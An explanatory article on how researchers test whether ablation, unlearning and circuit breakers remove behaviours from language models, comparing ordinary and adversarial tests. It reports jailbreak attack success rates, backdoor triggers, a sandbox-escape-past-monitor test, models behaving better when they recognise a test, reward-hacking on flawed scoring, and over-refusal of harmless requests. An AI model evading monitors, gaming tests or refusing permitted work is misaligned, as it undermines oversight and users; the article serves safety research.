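# Testing whether interventions remove a neural network's behaviours: ordinary and adversarial evidence

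## What does it mean to remove a behaviour from a neural network?

Behaviour removal means changing a trained neural network so that it stops doing one particular thing, such as writing toxic text or answering questions about a hazardous subject, while the rest of what it does stays the same. A language model trained to predict text from the web also learns to predict the abusive text there, and its developers rarely have a list of the documents responsible. Training a new model on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers usually alter the existing one and then test whether the change worked.

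In an ordinary test, researchers run the altered model on inputs sampled from normal use or a standard benchmark. In an adversarial test, they search, within stated limits, for inputs or further changes to the model that bring the behaviour back, and they usually score the test by the share of attempts that succeed. Altered models often pass ordinary tests but fail adversarial ones. Explaining why requires some knowledge of how a network works and a precise definition of removal.

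### Components, circuits and ablation

Training sets a network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Most language models are transformers. They take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and output a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens in between as communication through a shared channel, the residual stream. For each token, the stream is a running sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far, and each layer takes its input from this sum. Attention heads carry information between token positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector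 to the stream, scaled by how strongly the input activates the neuron. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in the first layer can affect the last layer directly.

A component is any part of the network that researchers choose to treat as a unit, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. A route is any path of computation from input to output that can produce the behaviour, whether or not it is part of a circuit that someone has proposed.

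Ablation tests such accounts by switching a component off. A network has no "off" value, so the researcher has to replace the component's output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change how much damage an ablation does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value can do by passing false information to later layers. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task in which it has to complete a sentence with the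 right name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as replacement with the mean. Zero ablation therefore overstated a typical component's importance, because most of the damage came from inserting the zero.

Zero ablation can also distort results in the other direction, by making a circuit look better than it is. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the components that a method had picked out as necessary gave results within seven points of each other under all three kinds of ablation. Keeping only those components (the circuit) and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. Zeroing the rest of the network favours the circuit because it also deletes the components that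 had been pushing against the prediction.

Researchers can use ablation as an intervention as well as a measurement, by finding the parts of the network that produce an unwanted behaviour and leaving them switched off. Among the main alternatives, fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset and shifts weights throughout the model. Unlearning changes a trained model, usually by further training, so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. In the common form that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, it adds a learned vector to the residual stream while the model runs.

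### A definition, and what it is relative to

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) gives one of the few formal definitions of behaviour removal. It defines a behaviour as a distribution D of inputs paired with correct outputs on which a model M has low average loss, L(M, D) < K, where the researcher sets the threshold K. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next, so under this definition a model has the behaviour of writing toxic text if it predicts toxic text well.

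Removing the behaviour means producing an altered model M* that meets two conditions:

- Efficacy: the altered model has high loss on the behaviour, L(M*, D) > K.
- Specificity: for every behaviour D′ completely disjoint from D, the loss does not rise, L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′).

"Completely disjoint" means that no input has a positive probability under both distributions (formally, the total variation distance between them is 1).

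This definition makes every claim of removal relative to D. Suppose D consists of toxic English comments from one web forum. The same abuse in another language, or after an odd preamble, has probability zero under D, so the efficacy condition does not cover it. If the original model predicts that text well, the text counts as a disjoint behaviour, and the specificity condition, read literally, requires the altered model to keep predicting it well. This unwanted result comes from choosing a D narrower than the intended behaviour, which seems hard to avoid for a behaviour as loosely defined as toxicity.

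Averaging the loss over D leaves a second gap, because the average can exceed K even when the loss stays low on a small share of the inputs in D.

Whether an intervention looks specific also depends on what one tests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, split specificity into three checks: whether general abilities survive, whether closely related behaviours survive, and whether those related behaviours still hold under adversarial inputs. They applied five steering methods to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models passed the first two checks, which are the usual ones, because they kept their general abilities and still largely refused plainly harmful requests. But they failed the third, becoming much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

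Ablating a circuit can make a behaviour disappear largely by damaging parts that every task needs, and an efficacy score alone would not show this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, then ablated each circuit and tested every task. With one standard extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The gap was 5.4 points with a second method.

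### Cutting twelve edges in GPT-2

Li and colleagues tried out their definition on toxic text in GPT-2 Small. They used what they call targeted edge ablation, which cuts connections between components but leaves the components in place.

They first rewrote the model as a graph. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, which makes 156 components, or 158 nodes with the input and the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and each term can be treated as an edge. There are 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs of nodes. Heads in the same layer do not feed one another, which rules out 66 pairs in each of 12 layers, or 792, and leaves 11,611 edges. Cutting the edge from head A to head B replaces A's term only in B's input, so A still contributes to the other nodes it feeds.

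Next they learned which edges to cut. Each edge gets a mask value w between 0 and 1, and the receiving node gets w times the true value plus (1 − w) times the replacement value. All the mask values start at 1, which is the intact model. Training then adjusts the mask, and not the model's weights, to minimise a loss with three terms:

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × penalty for cutting edges

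The first term keeps the model competent. The second is subtracted, so the loss falls as the mask makes toxic text harder to predict. Its weight, α, is 0.2 in the main run. The third term favours few cuts. Its weight, λ, grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then reduces their number. At the end, the method permanently cuts every edge whose mask value is at or below a threshold and restores the rest to full strength.

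The researchers used 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as ordinary text. They took the toxic text from posts on 4chan's politics board that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The search selected 12 edges with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation at α = 0.15.

The argument for using a mask instead of simply fine-tuning was that fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so a model fine-tuned on few bad examples could memorise them and still produce other toxic text. A mask over 11,611 edges has much less room to memorise, and it can only remove information from the model's computation.

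They compared the two masks with three other interventions. Gradient ascent trains the model only to do badly on toxic text. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Joint fine-tuning changes all the weights to minimise the first two terms of the loss above.

| Model | Toxicity of output on the most toxic prompts (0 to 1) | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text placed after toxic text |
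|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

Cutting 12 edges, about 0.1% of the total, reduced toxicity on the worst prompts from 0.944 to 0.567 and left the model about as coherent as before. Joint fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic output, reducing it to 0.008 on prompts not used in training, so memorisation does not explain the result on this measure. But the fine-tuned model had also partly learned to break down whenever toxic text appeared. When ordinary text followed toxic text, its loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model was giving the correct next token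 roughly a sixteenth of its former probability.

The gains from ablation are probably smaller than they look on the "most toxic prompts", which are those where the original model's output scored above 0.9. If the model samples its output at random, selecting on that score exaggerates the starting point, because a second run of the unaltered model would probably score lower too. Over all the toxic prompts, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.328 with 12 edges cut and to 0.280 with 84.

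The ablated models hardly satisfy the paper's own definition of removal. Efficacy means high loss on toxic text, but cutting 12 edges raised that loss only from 4.954 to 5.027, and cutting 84 lowered it slightly. Task arithmetic raised the loss more, although Li and colleagues write that the 12-edge cut beat it on every measure. They treated a loss under 5 as low when they picked out the sequences that the original model predicts well, and on those sequences both ablated models stayed under 5. The loss probably changed little because most words in a toxic comment are ordinary, so a model can become less likely to produce the offensive ones without much effect on the average. Still, the two measures of efficacy give different results, and the paper's case for success depends on generated text.

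All of these figures come from ordinary tests. The researchers evaluated the models on held-out toxic text, prompts and web pages from the same sources as the training data. They did not try to restore the toxicity, either by searching for inputs that would bring it back or by training the models further. In their appendix on limitations, they instead say that resampled replacement values might be better than zeros or means, that finer components would allow more precise cuts, and that stronger baselines would make the comparison more convincing.

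A smaller experiment in the same paper removed a behaviour more completely. Using 30 examples of one handwritten digit, the researchers cut 400 of about 38,000 edges in a small image classifier, then again tested it on held-out samples. Accuracy on that digit fell from near-perfect to 21 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99 to 97 percent.

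*Circuit Breaking*, a workshop paper, studied a model that was already small and old in 2023, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest. Later work has tried to design models from the start so that capabilities can be removed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models with separate subsets of parameters for particular capabilities. Ablating a subset is meant to remove its capability, and the paper compares these models with models that were never trained on the relevant data.

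### Three states that look alike

If an intervention had done better than the 12-edge cut and an ordinary test had found no toxicity, the model could still be in any of three states.

Showing that a behaviour is gone requires a comparison, because a strong enough probe can create a behaviour as well as uncover one. A behaviour can be called gone when a stated class of probes recovers no more of it than the same probes would produce in a model that never had it. Work on deleting training data has a similar standard. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that "machine unlearning" should refer only to methods whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data in question. It points out that many benchmarks never make that comparison and only check that the model fails to give the expected answers.

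Retraining a model without the unwanted data is an imperfect standard for removing a behaviour. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because models generalise. The result also depends on where the retraining starts. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and could restore much of the supposedly unlearned information after most of them. Jang could also restore it in models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, which had kept useful features from the earlier training.

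Alternatively, the behaviour may be absent on all the inputs anyone would normally try, while the network keeps the means of producing it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this in GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of the model above. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations to train the model to prefer the non-toxic ones, and its average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The neurons that promote toxic words were almost unchanged, but the training had shifted the residual stream so that it activated them less. Multiplying the input weights of seven of those neurons by ten brought toxicity back to 0.458.

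Being able to restore a behaviour through a few components does not show that training removed it by quieting them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the toxic neurons in four models to their activity after training and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity from training. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons.

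*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that toy networks can all stop reporting a feature yet differ in how much of its signal remains inside. The network compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and reconstructs them, and the researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature. Their detection score is how often an input with the feature outscores one without it, so 0.5 is chance. When the compression step stayed fixed during this training, detection was 0.505, and restoring a single number in the output layer raised it to 0.815. When the compression step could also change at full speed, the same repair gave 0.501. The signal inside had become much weaker, though more flexible predictors could still pick up traces of it.

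Whether a behaviour counts as removed or only suppressed depends on which probes are allowed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) excludes probes that change the weights. It calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it, and erased if none of these can, even if light fine-tuning would bring some of it back. Under this definition, an adversarial test with access to the weights can still recover some "erased" knowledge.

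In the remaining state, the behaviour is suppressed unless the input contains a cue, a feature that switches it back on. Someone may have planted the cue in training, or it may be an accident of how the network learned. An ordinary test will not detect the behaviour if its inputs lack the cue.

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, built a very small example of the accidental kind. They ablated part of a two-input network to remove a skill, then tested it on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs. None of these tests detected the skill. A solver, a program that checks a claim over a whole region of inputs at once, found that the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide between neighbouring grid points. They had constructed this network on purpose, but ordinary training also occasionally produced such pockets. A search over 80 trained networks of each size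 found no pockets in networks with two or three inputs and three in networks with four or five.

They also proved that no finite set of fixed tests can certify that a skill is absent from a whole region of inputs. Given any finite list of test inputs, one can choose a gap between them and add three neurons whose combined output is zero at every tested point and positive inside the gap. The result still holds if the tester chooses each input based on earlier answers, as long as the procedure is deterministic and looks only at outputs. The proof does not cover testers that pick inputs at random or methods that examine the weights.

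## How does an adversarial test differ from an ordinary one?

An ordinary test estimates the average rate of a behaviour, and an adversarial test estimates the highest rate that any allowed probe can produce. The average rate can be close to zero even when the highest rate is 100 percent.

### An average and a maximum

Write b(M, x) for the probability that model M shows the behaviour on input x, according to a stated criterion. An ordinary test estimates the average of b over a distribution D of inputs:

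average case = E[ b(M, x) ], with x drawn from D

Researchers draw n inputs from D, run the model on each, and report the share on which the behaviour appeared.

An adversarial test starts from a set P of allowed probes. A probe p may change the input, the model or both, and M_p and x_p stand for the changed model and input:

worst case = maximum of b(M_p, x_p) over all p in P

P is usually far too large to test in full, so testers set a budget of B attempts and use a search procedure to choose them, often based on the results of earlier attempts. The best attempt gives a lower bound on the worst case. A larger budget or a better search can raise that bound even if the model stays the same.

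Attack success rate, the usual score for adversarial tests, combines the two formulas by taking the maximum over attempts at each request, then averaging over requests. Testers search for a successful probe for each request on a list and report the share of requests for which they find one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the threat model behind such a rate as a criterion for success, a distribution of requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can change. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

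### Classes of probe

The set P usually combines several classes of probe, which differ in how much access they require.

| Class | What the tester varies | Access needed | Budget counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Wording, language or spelling of the request | Sending prompts | Prompts |
| Added context | Text around the request, such as instructions, a fictional setting or examples | Sending prompts, sometimes control of the system prompt | Prompts, length of context |
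| Several turns | A conversation in which each message builds on the model's last reply | A chat that keeps its history | Conversations, hours of human work |
| Optimised text | Tokens that an automatic search selects | The model's replies for some methods, its weights for others | Queries, search steps |
| Changed activations | The vectors that the model computes or receives in place of tokens | The running model's internals | Search steps, size of the change |
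| Changed weights | The model itself, for example through brief further training | A copy of the weights, or a service that fine-tunes them | Training examples, training steps |

Testers produce optimised text in very different ways. In some methods, a second language model rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies. Others, including the widely used GCG, need the weights because they calculate which token swaps would make a chosen reply more likely. A tester can also optimise text against one model and then try it on another, which researchers call a transfer attack.

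An attack that needs less access to a model can succeed more often than one that needs more. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. Plain harmful requests succeeded 12.4 percent of the time, GCG 44.5 percent, optimised input vectors 80.4 percent and changed activations 91.2 percent. Prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, succeeded 84.9 percent of the time, and some companies offer it to ordinary customers.

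Manually written jailbreaks succeeded 8.3 percent of the time, less often than the plain requests. A tester looking for the worst case therefore has to try the plain requests too.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability r on each independent draw from D. The chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

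r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

With no failures in 800 prompts, r is 0.37 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, solves for the number of prompts instead and finds that ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299.

Such bounds still allow many failures. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts has a 45 percent chance of passing an 800-prompt test. Over 1,000 independent attempts, its chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If it served a million similar requests a day, it would fail on about 1,000 of them. The bound also assumes the prompts are independent, so 800 variations on ten templates provide less evidence than 800 separate draws.

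Random sampling will almost always miss a cue that is rare in normal use. Suppose a model always shows the behaviour when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one of every ten million ordinary prompts. A sample of 800 has a 0.008 percent chance of including it, and a tester would need about 30 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The 800-prompt test that found no cases would still be correct that the average rate is below 0.4 percent, but anyone who knew the phrase could produce the behaviour at will.

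A phrase that triggers the behaviour is easier for an adversarial search to find if similar phrases make the behaviour slightly more likely, because the search can keep the changes that raise that likelihood. If only the exact phrase has any effect, a search that uses only the network's replies is also guesswork.

A failed search is usually weak evidence and a successful one strong, because one reproducible example proves that some probe in P recovers the behaviour, while proving that none does would mean covering all of P. Kaur expresses the difference as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds between two hypotheses, such as that a model can produce a certain output under some probe and that it cannot. If a test procedure gives false positives 1 percent of the time, a reproduced success multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce the output. When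 the output is rare, a test that doesn't find it barely changes those odds, because that result is likely under both hypotheses.

The asymmetry is weaker when the question is how common a failure is. Kaur compares failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 using 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A test with no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and a test with one failure multiplies them by 1.54, so neither result is strong evidence for either rate. If the rates are instead 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a test with no failures divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. Ordinary tests with no failures are therefore good evidence that a behaviour is not common.

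A failed search can also be strong evidence that a behaviour is gone, if the search would very probably have found it in a model that still had it. In Kaur's example, a procedure elicits harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the procedure fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive test would need about 4,400 prompts without a single harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harm is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Testers rarely know how often their own methods succeed on unsafe models, but they can estimate this by planting a known behaviour and counting how often the search finds it.

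### Recovering a behaviour or teaching it

A successful probe may have taught the model the behaviour, which is why the standard for calling a behaviour gone includes a control, a model that never had it. Testers run the same probe on both models and subtract:

recovered = score of the altered model under the probe − score of the never-had-it model under the same probe

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on four-option questions about some subject to 25 percent, which is chance. A relearning attack (brief further training on related text) then raises its accuracy to 60 percent. If the same training raises a model that never learned the subject from 25 to 57 percent, nearly all the gain was new learning. If it raises that model only to 30 percent, the unlearned model had probably kept much of what it needed to answer the questions.

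Kaur's ratio leads to the same requirement. A procedure that succeeds on 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones has a high attack success rate, but its success provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe.

The control matters more as the probe carries more information. A reworded question is very unlikely to contain the answer by accident, but a long added context can, and so can text optimised by a search to produce a particular reply. An optimised input vector has thousands of adjustable numbers for each token position. Further training can teach the network a behaviour it never had.

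For a planted behaviour, the control is easy to get, because the researcher can keep a copy of the model from before the planting. It is harder to get for knowledge from pretraining, because the researcher has to train a second model without the relevant data. Starting that second model from an existing checkpoint saves money but can spoil the comparison, as it did for Jang's image classifiers.

The tester also needs to run a separate search against the control model. Text optimised against the altered model may fail on the control simply because the two models' weights differ, which would make the altered model seem to have kept more of the behaviour than it did.

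### How attack success rates mislead

A test's criterion for success can fail to detect the behaviour. In 2026 a researcher reproduced two published methods for removing a backdoor, which is a behaviour planted in a model so that a particular phrase triggers it. The researcher trained two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer any question with the same refusal sentence whenever the phrase was present. One method ablated attention heads, and the other subtracted a vector from the activations at one layer.

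The original score treated the backdoor as active only if the reply contained the exact planted sentence. On that measure, subtracting the vector was 95 percent effective on Llama-2. But at the layer with the best score, 69.5 percent of the replies were a slightly different sentence of refusal. The researcher therefore had a language model sort the replies into good, strange, wrong and refused, checked its judgement against 280 hand-labelled replies, and used a new measure:

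effectiveness = share of good answers after removal ÷ share expected without the backdoor phrase

For Llama-2, the ratio was 30.47 ÷ 65.63, or 46 percent, even at the best layer. For Qwen, effectiveness dropped from 75 to 28 percent. The estimated effectiveness of ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 fell from about 30 percent to 1 percent.

The new measure counts any bad answer as a failure, including those the intervention caused, so the 54 percent failure rate on Llama-2 partly reflects damage and not only the surviving backdoor. Exact matching still led to a worse intervention because it favoured layer 20, whereas subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

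The number of attempts matters as much as the criterion. If each attempt on a request has a 2 percent chance of success, the success rate is 2 percent with one attempt and 64 percent when the best of 50 attempts is counted. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

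Risks can also differ when one-attempt success rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The average one-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of success rates across requests changed greatly. In a hypothetical case where half the requests always succeed and half never do, the overall success rate is 50 percent whether each request is tried once or 50 times. If every request instead succeeds half the time, the rate rises from 50 percent with one attempt to almost 100 percent with 50.

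Repeated attempts also make a false success more likely. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, 50 attempts on a request have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one. Testers can reduce this risk by having a second judge, or a person, check the selected reply.

Some success rates also exclude runs in which the model refused to try. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox without setting off a monitor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. Counting the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try, the rate was about 16 percent. The 45 percent rate is better for estimating what the model can do once it tries,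 and the 16 percent rate for how often it succeeded in this test.

### Circuit breakers and the attacks that followed

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 to stop harmful output under attacks the developer had not foreseen. The method directly changes the model's activations on harmful text and, despite its name, does not identify a circuit. The version they tested most is representation rerouting. They cite the edge-cutting work of Li, Davies and Nadeau as an earlier attempt that had proved insufficient.

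They begin with a set of harmful replies and a set of ordinary conversations. For a model that already refuses harmful requests, they often delete the request and keep only the harmful reply, so that training concerns what happens after a refusal has failed. They freeze one copy of the model and train another through small added weight matrices, comparing the two copies' activations on the same text. The loss is:

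c₁ × max(0, cosine similarity) on harmful text + c₂ × distance on ordinary text

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text from changing. At the start of training only the first term has any weight, and by the end the two have equal weight.

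When a model with this training begins a harmful reply, it tends to break off or produce nonsense. The training is argued to work against new attacks because a model must produce similar activations to write a harmful reply, whatever the prompt. If training disrupts those activations, the developer does not need to predict the endless prompts that attackers can find.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3 and on Mistral-7B-Instruct, another open-weight model. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

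| Attack | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Manual jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the prompt) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
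| Changed activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average, including three other attacks | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The averages fell by 87 percent for Mistral and 90 percent for Llama-3. The researchers had not trained against these attacks, although they used some fixed attack prompts from a validation set to choose their settings. Scores on two standard sets of capability tests fell by less than 1 percent.

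Each model's highest attack success rate is closer to a worst-case measure than its average is. For Mistral, the highest rate fell from 95.0 to 23.3 percent. The 23.3 percent is a lower bound on the worst case, because different attacks may succeed on different requests. The protection also depended on the training examples. A model trained on harmful replies about cybercrime alone had an attack success rate of 4.4 percent on cybercrime and 80.1 percent on misinformation.

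Outside researchers examined the released models within days. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that the method raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 4 to 38.5 percent on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look alarming. One of those researchers, posting as tbenthompson, argued that these extra refusals account for part of the apparent gain in robustness. The easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to have it refuse more borderline requests, but this doesn't make it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In one trial the model refused to help someone with Covid find treatment because the request included a phrase about not breaking the law.

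It is unclear how much of the gain came from extra refusals. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, tbenthompson found a much smaller rise in refusals, from 5.5 to 9 percent. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* pointed out that the model also rejected harmful requests that were in French or contained no alarming words. A fairer comparison would first bring both models to the same refusal rate on harmless prompts and then attack them. Zou and colleagues did roughly this when they compared circuit breakers with a monitor that reads activations, but the original and altered Llama-3 in the same table were not matched, refusing 2.2 and 6.2 percent of WildChat prompts respectively.

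The second criticism in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* was that every attack in the original evaluation tried to make the model open its reply with a particular kind of agreeable phrase. Aiming for a different opening broke the defence in one case. A critic objected that the researchers had chosen the opening using the same single example they tested it on, and tbenthompson answered that the opening was only the fourth they had tried. The researchers' own attack, which used the model's internal activations to guide the choice of prompt text, also broke the model easily. Even so, tbenthompson called circuit breakers a major step forward.

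The largest change came from retuning an attack that Zou and colleagues had already used, which optimises the model's input vectors. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that the retuned attack had a success rate of 100 percent on both models, where the original evaluation had found 15.7 and 9.6 percent. The models were the same, so the low figures had reflected a weak search. Users of a closed model cannot feed it arbitrary vectors, and both papers call this threat model unrealistically strong, but the result still helps show whether the behaviour was removed. The original attack optimises only for an agreeable reply, so if the retuned one does the same, the harmful detail that follows probably comes from the model's own weights.

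A different search on a different model suggested almost complete protection. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a language model that generates attack text in bulk. With 200 tries per request, it succeeded against a circuit-breaker version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on none of 100 test requests and on 10 of 520 from AdvBench. The text came from optimisation against the unprotected model, so this was a transfer attack that did not adapt to the defence. Zero successes in 100 requests is also limited evidence of protection, since a true success rate of 10 in 520 would produce that result about 14 percent of the time.

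Other defences have failed as circuit breakers did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks, which testers tailor to each defence, bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

### Models that recognise a test

Both kinds of test assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, whether it writes this down or the recognition is visible only in its activations. Evaluation invariance is how far the model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Awareness does not distort the results if the model is invariant,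 but otherwise signs of a test prompt good behaviour.

Adding more prompts does not solve this problem. The 3/n bound assumes independent draws, but if a model infers once that it is being tested and then behaves well throughout, it has made only one choice. Kaur notes that all the results together can then carry no more information than that one choice does.

Recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网 adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it,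 and the 96 percent figure does not measure any effect on behaviour.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for such an effect. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to something it did. According to cheema, 43 percent of transcripts scored high enough to indicate that awareness shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

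*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws, so its low rates on obvious traps may not carry over to ordinary work.

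peralice calls the findings very tentative. Since the prompt told the model outright about the benchmark, the experiment also leaves open how often the model would recognise a test unaided. Researchers checking for removal could use the same design and run identical probes with and without signs of a test. A difference would show that the signs matter, but finding none would cover only the signs that the researchers thought to vary.

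## Can prompts bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to erase?

Prompts can often bring back much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to erase. The amount depends on the unlearning method, the model and especially the attack. Some of the apparent recovery probably comes from guesswork or hints in the prompt.

### How unlearning methods work

An unlearning method starts from two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of the subject, such as a collection of research papers, so the method has to generalise from it.

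Most methods minimise a weighted sum, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write in this general form:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The simplest forget loss comes from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text in the forget set. The loss is log π, where π is the probability the model gives to a forget-set answer. This has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing π down just as hard after the model has lost the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone soon made a model produce gibberish.

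Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares π with π₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

NPO forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (π/π₀)^β), averaged over the forget set

This loss cannot fall below zero, and it changes the model less as the answer becomes less likely. Each training step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β). The multiplier starts at 1, when π equals π₀. With β set to 1, it drops to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as at the start, and to 0.002 when it is a thousandth as likely.

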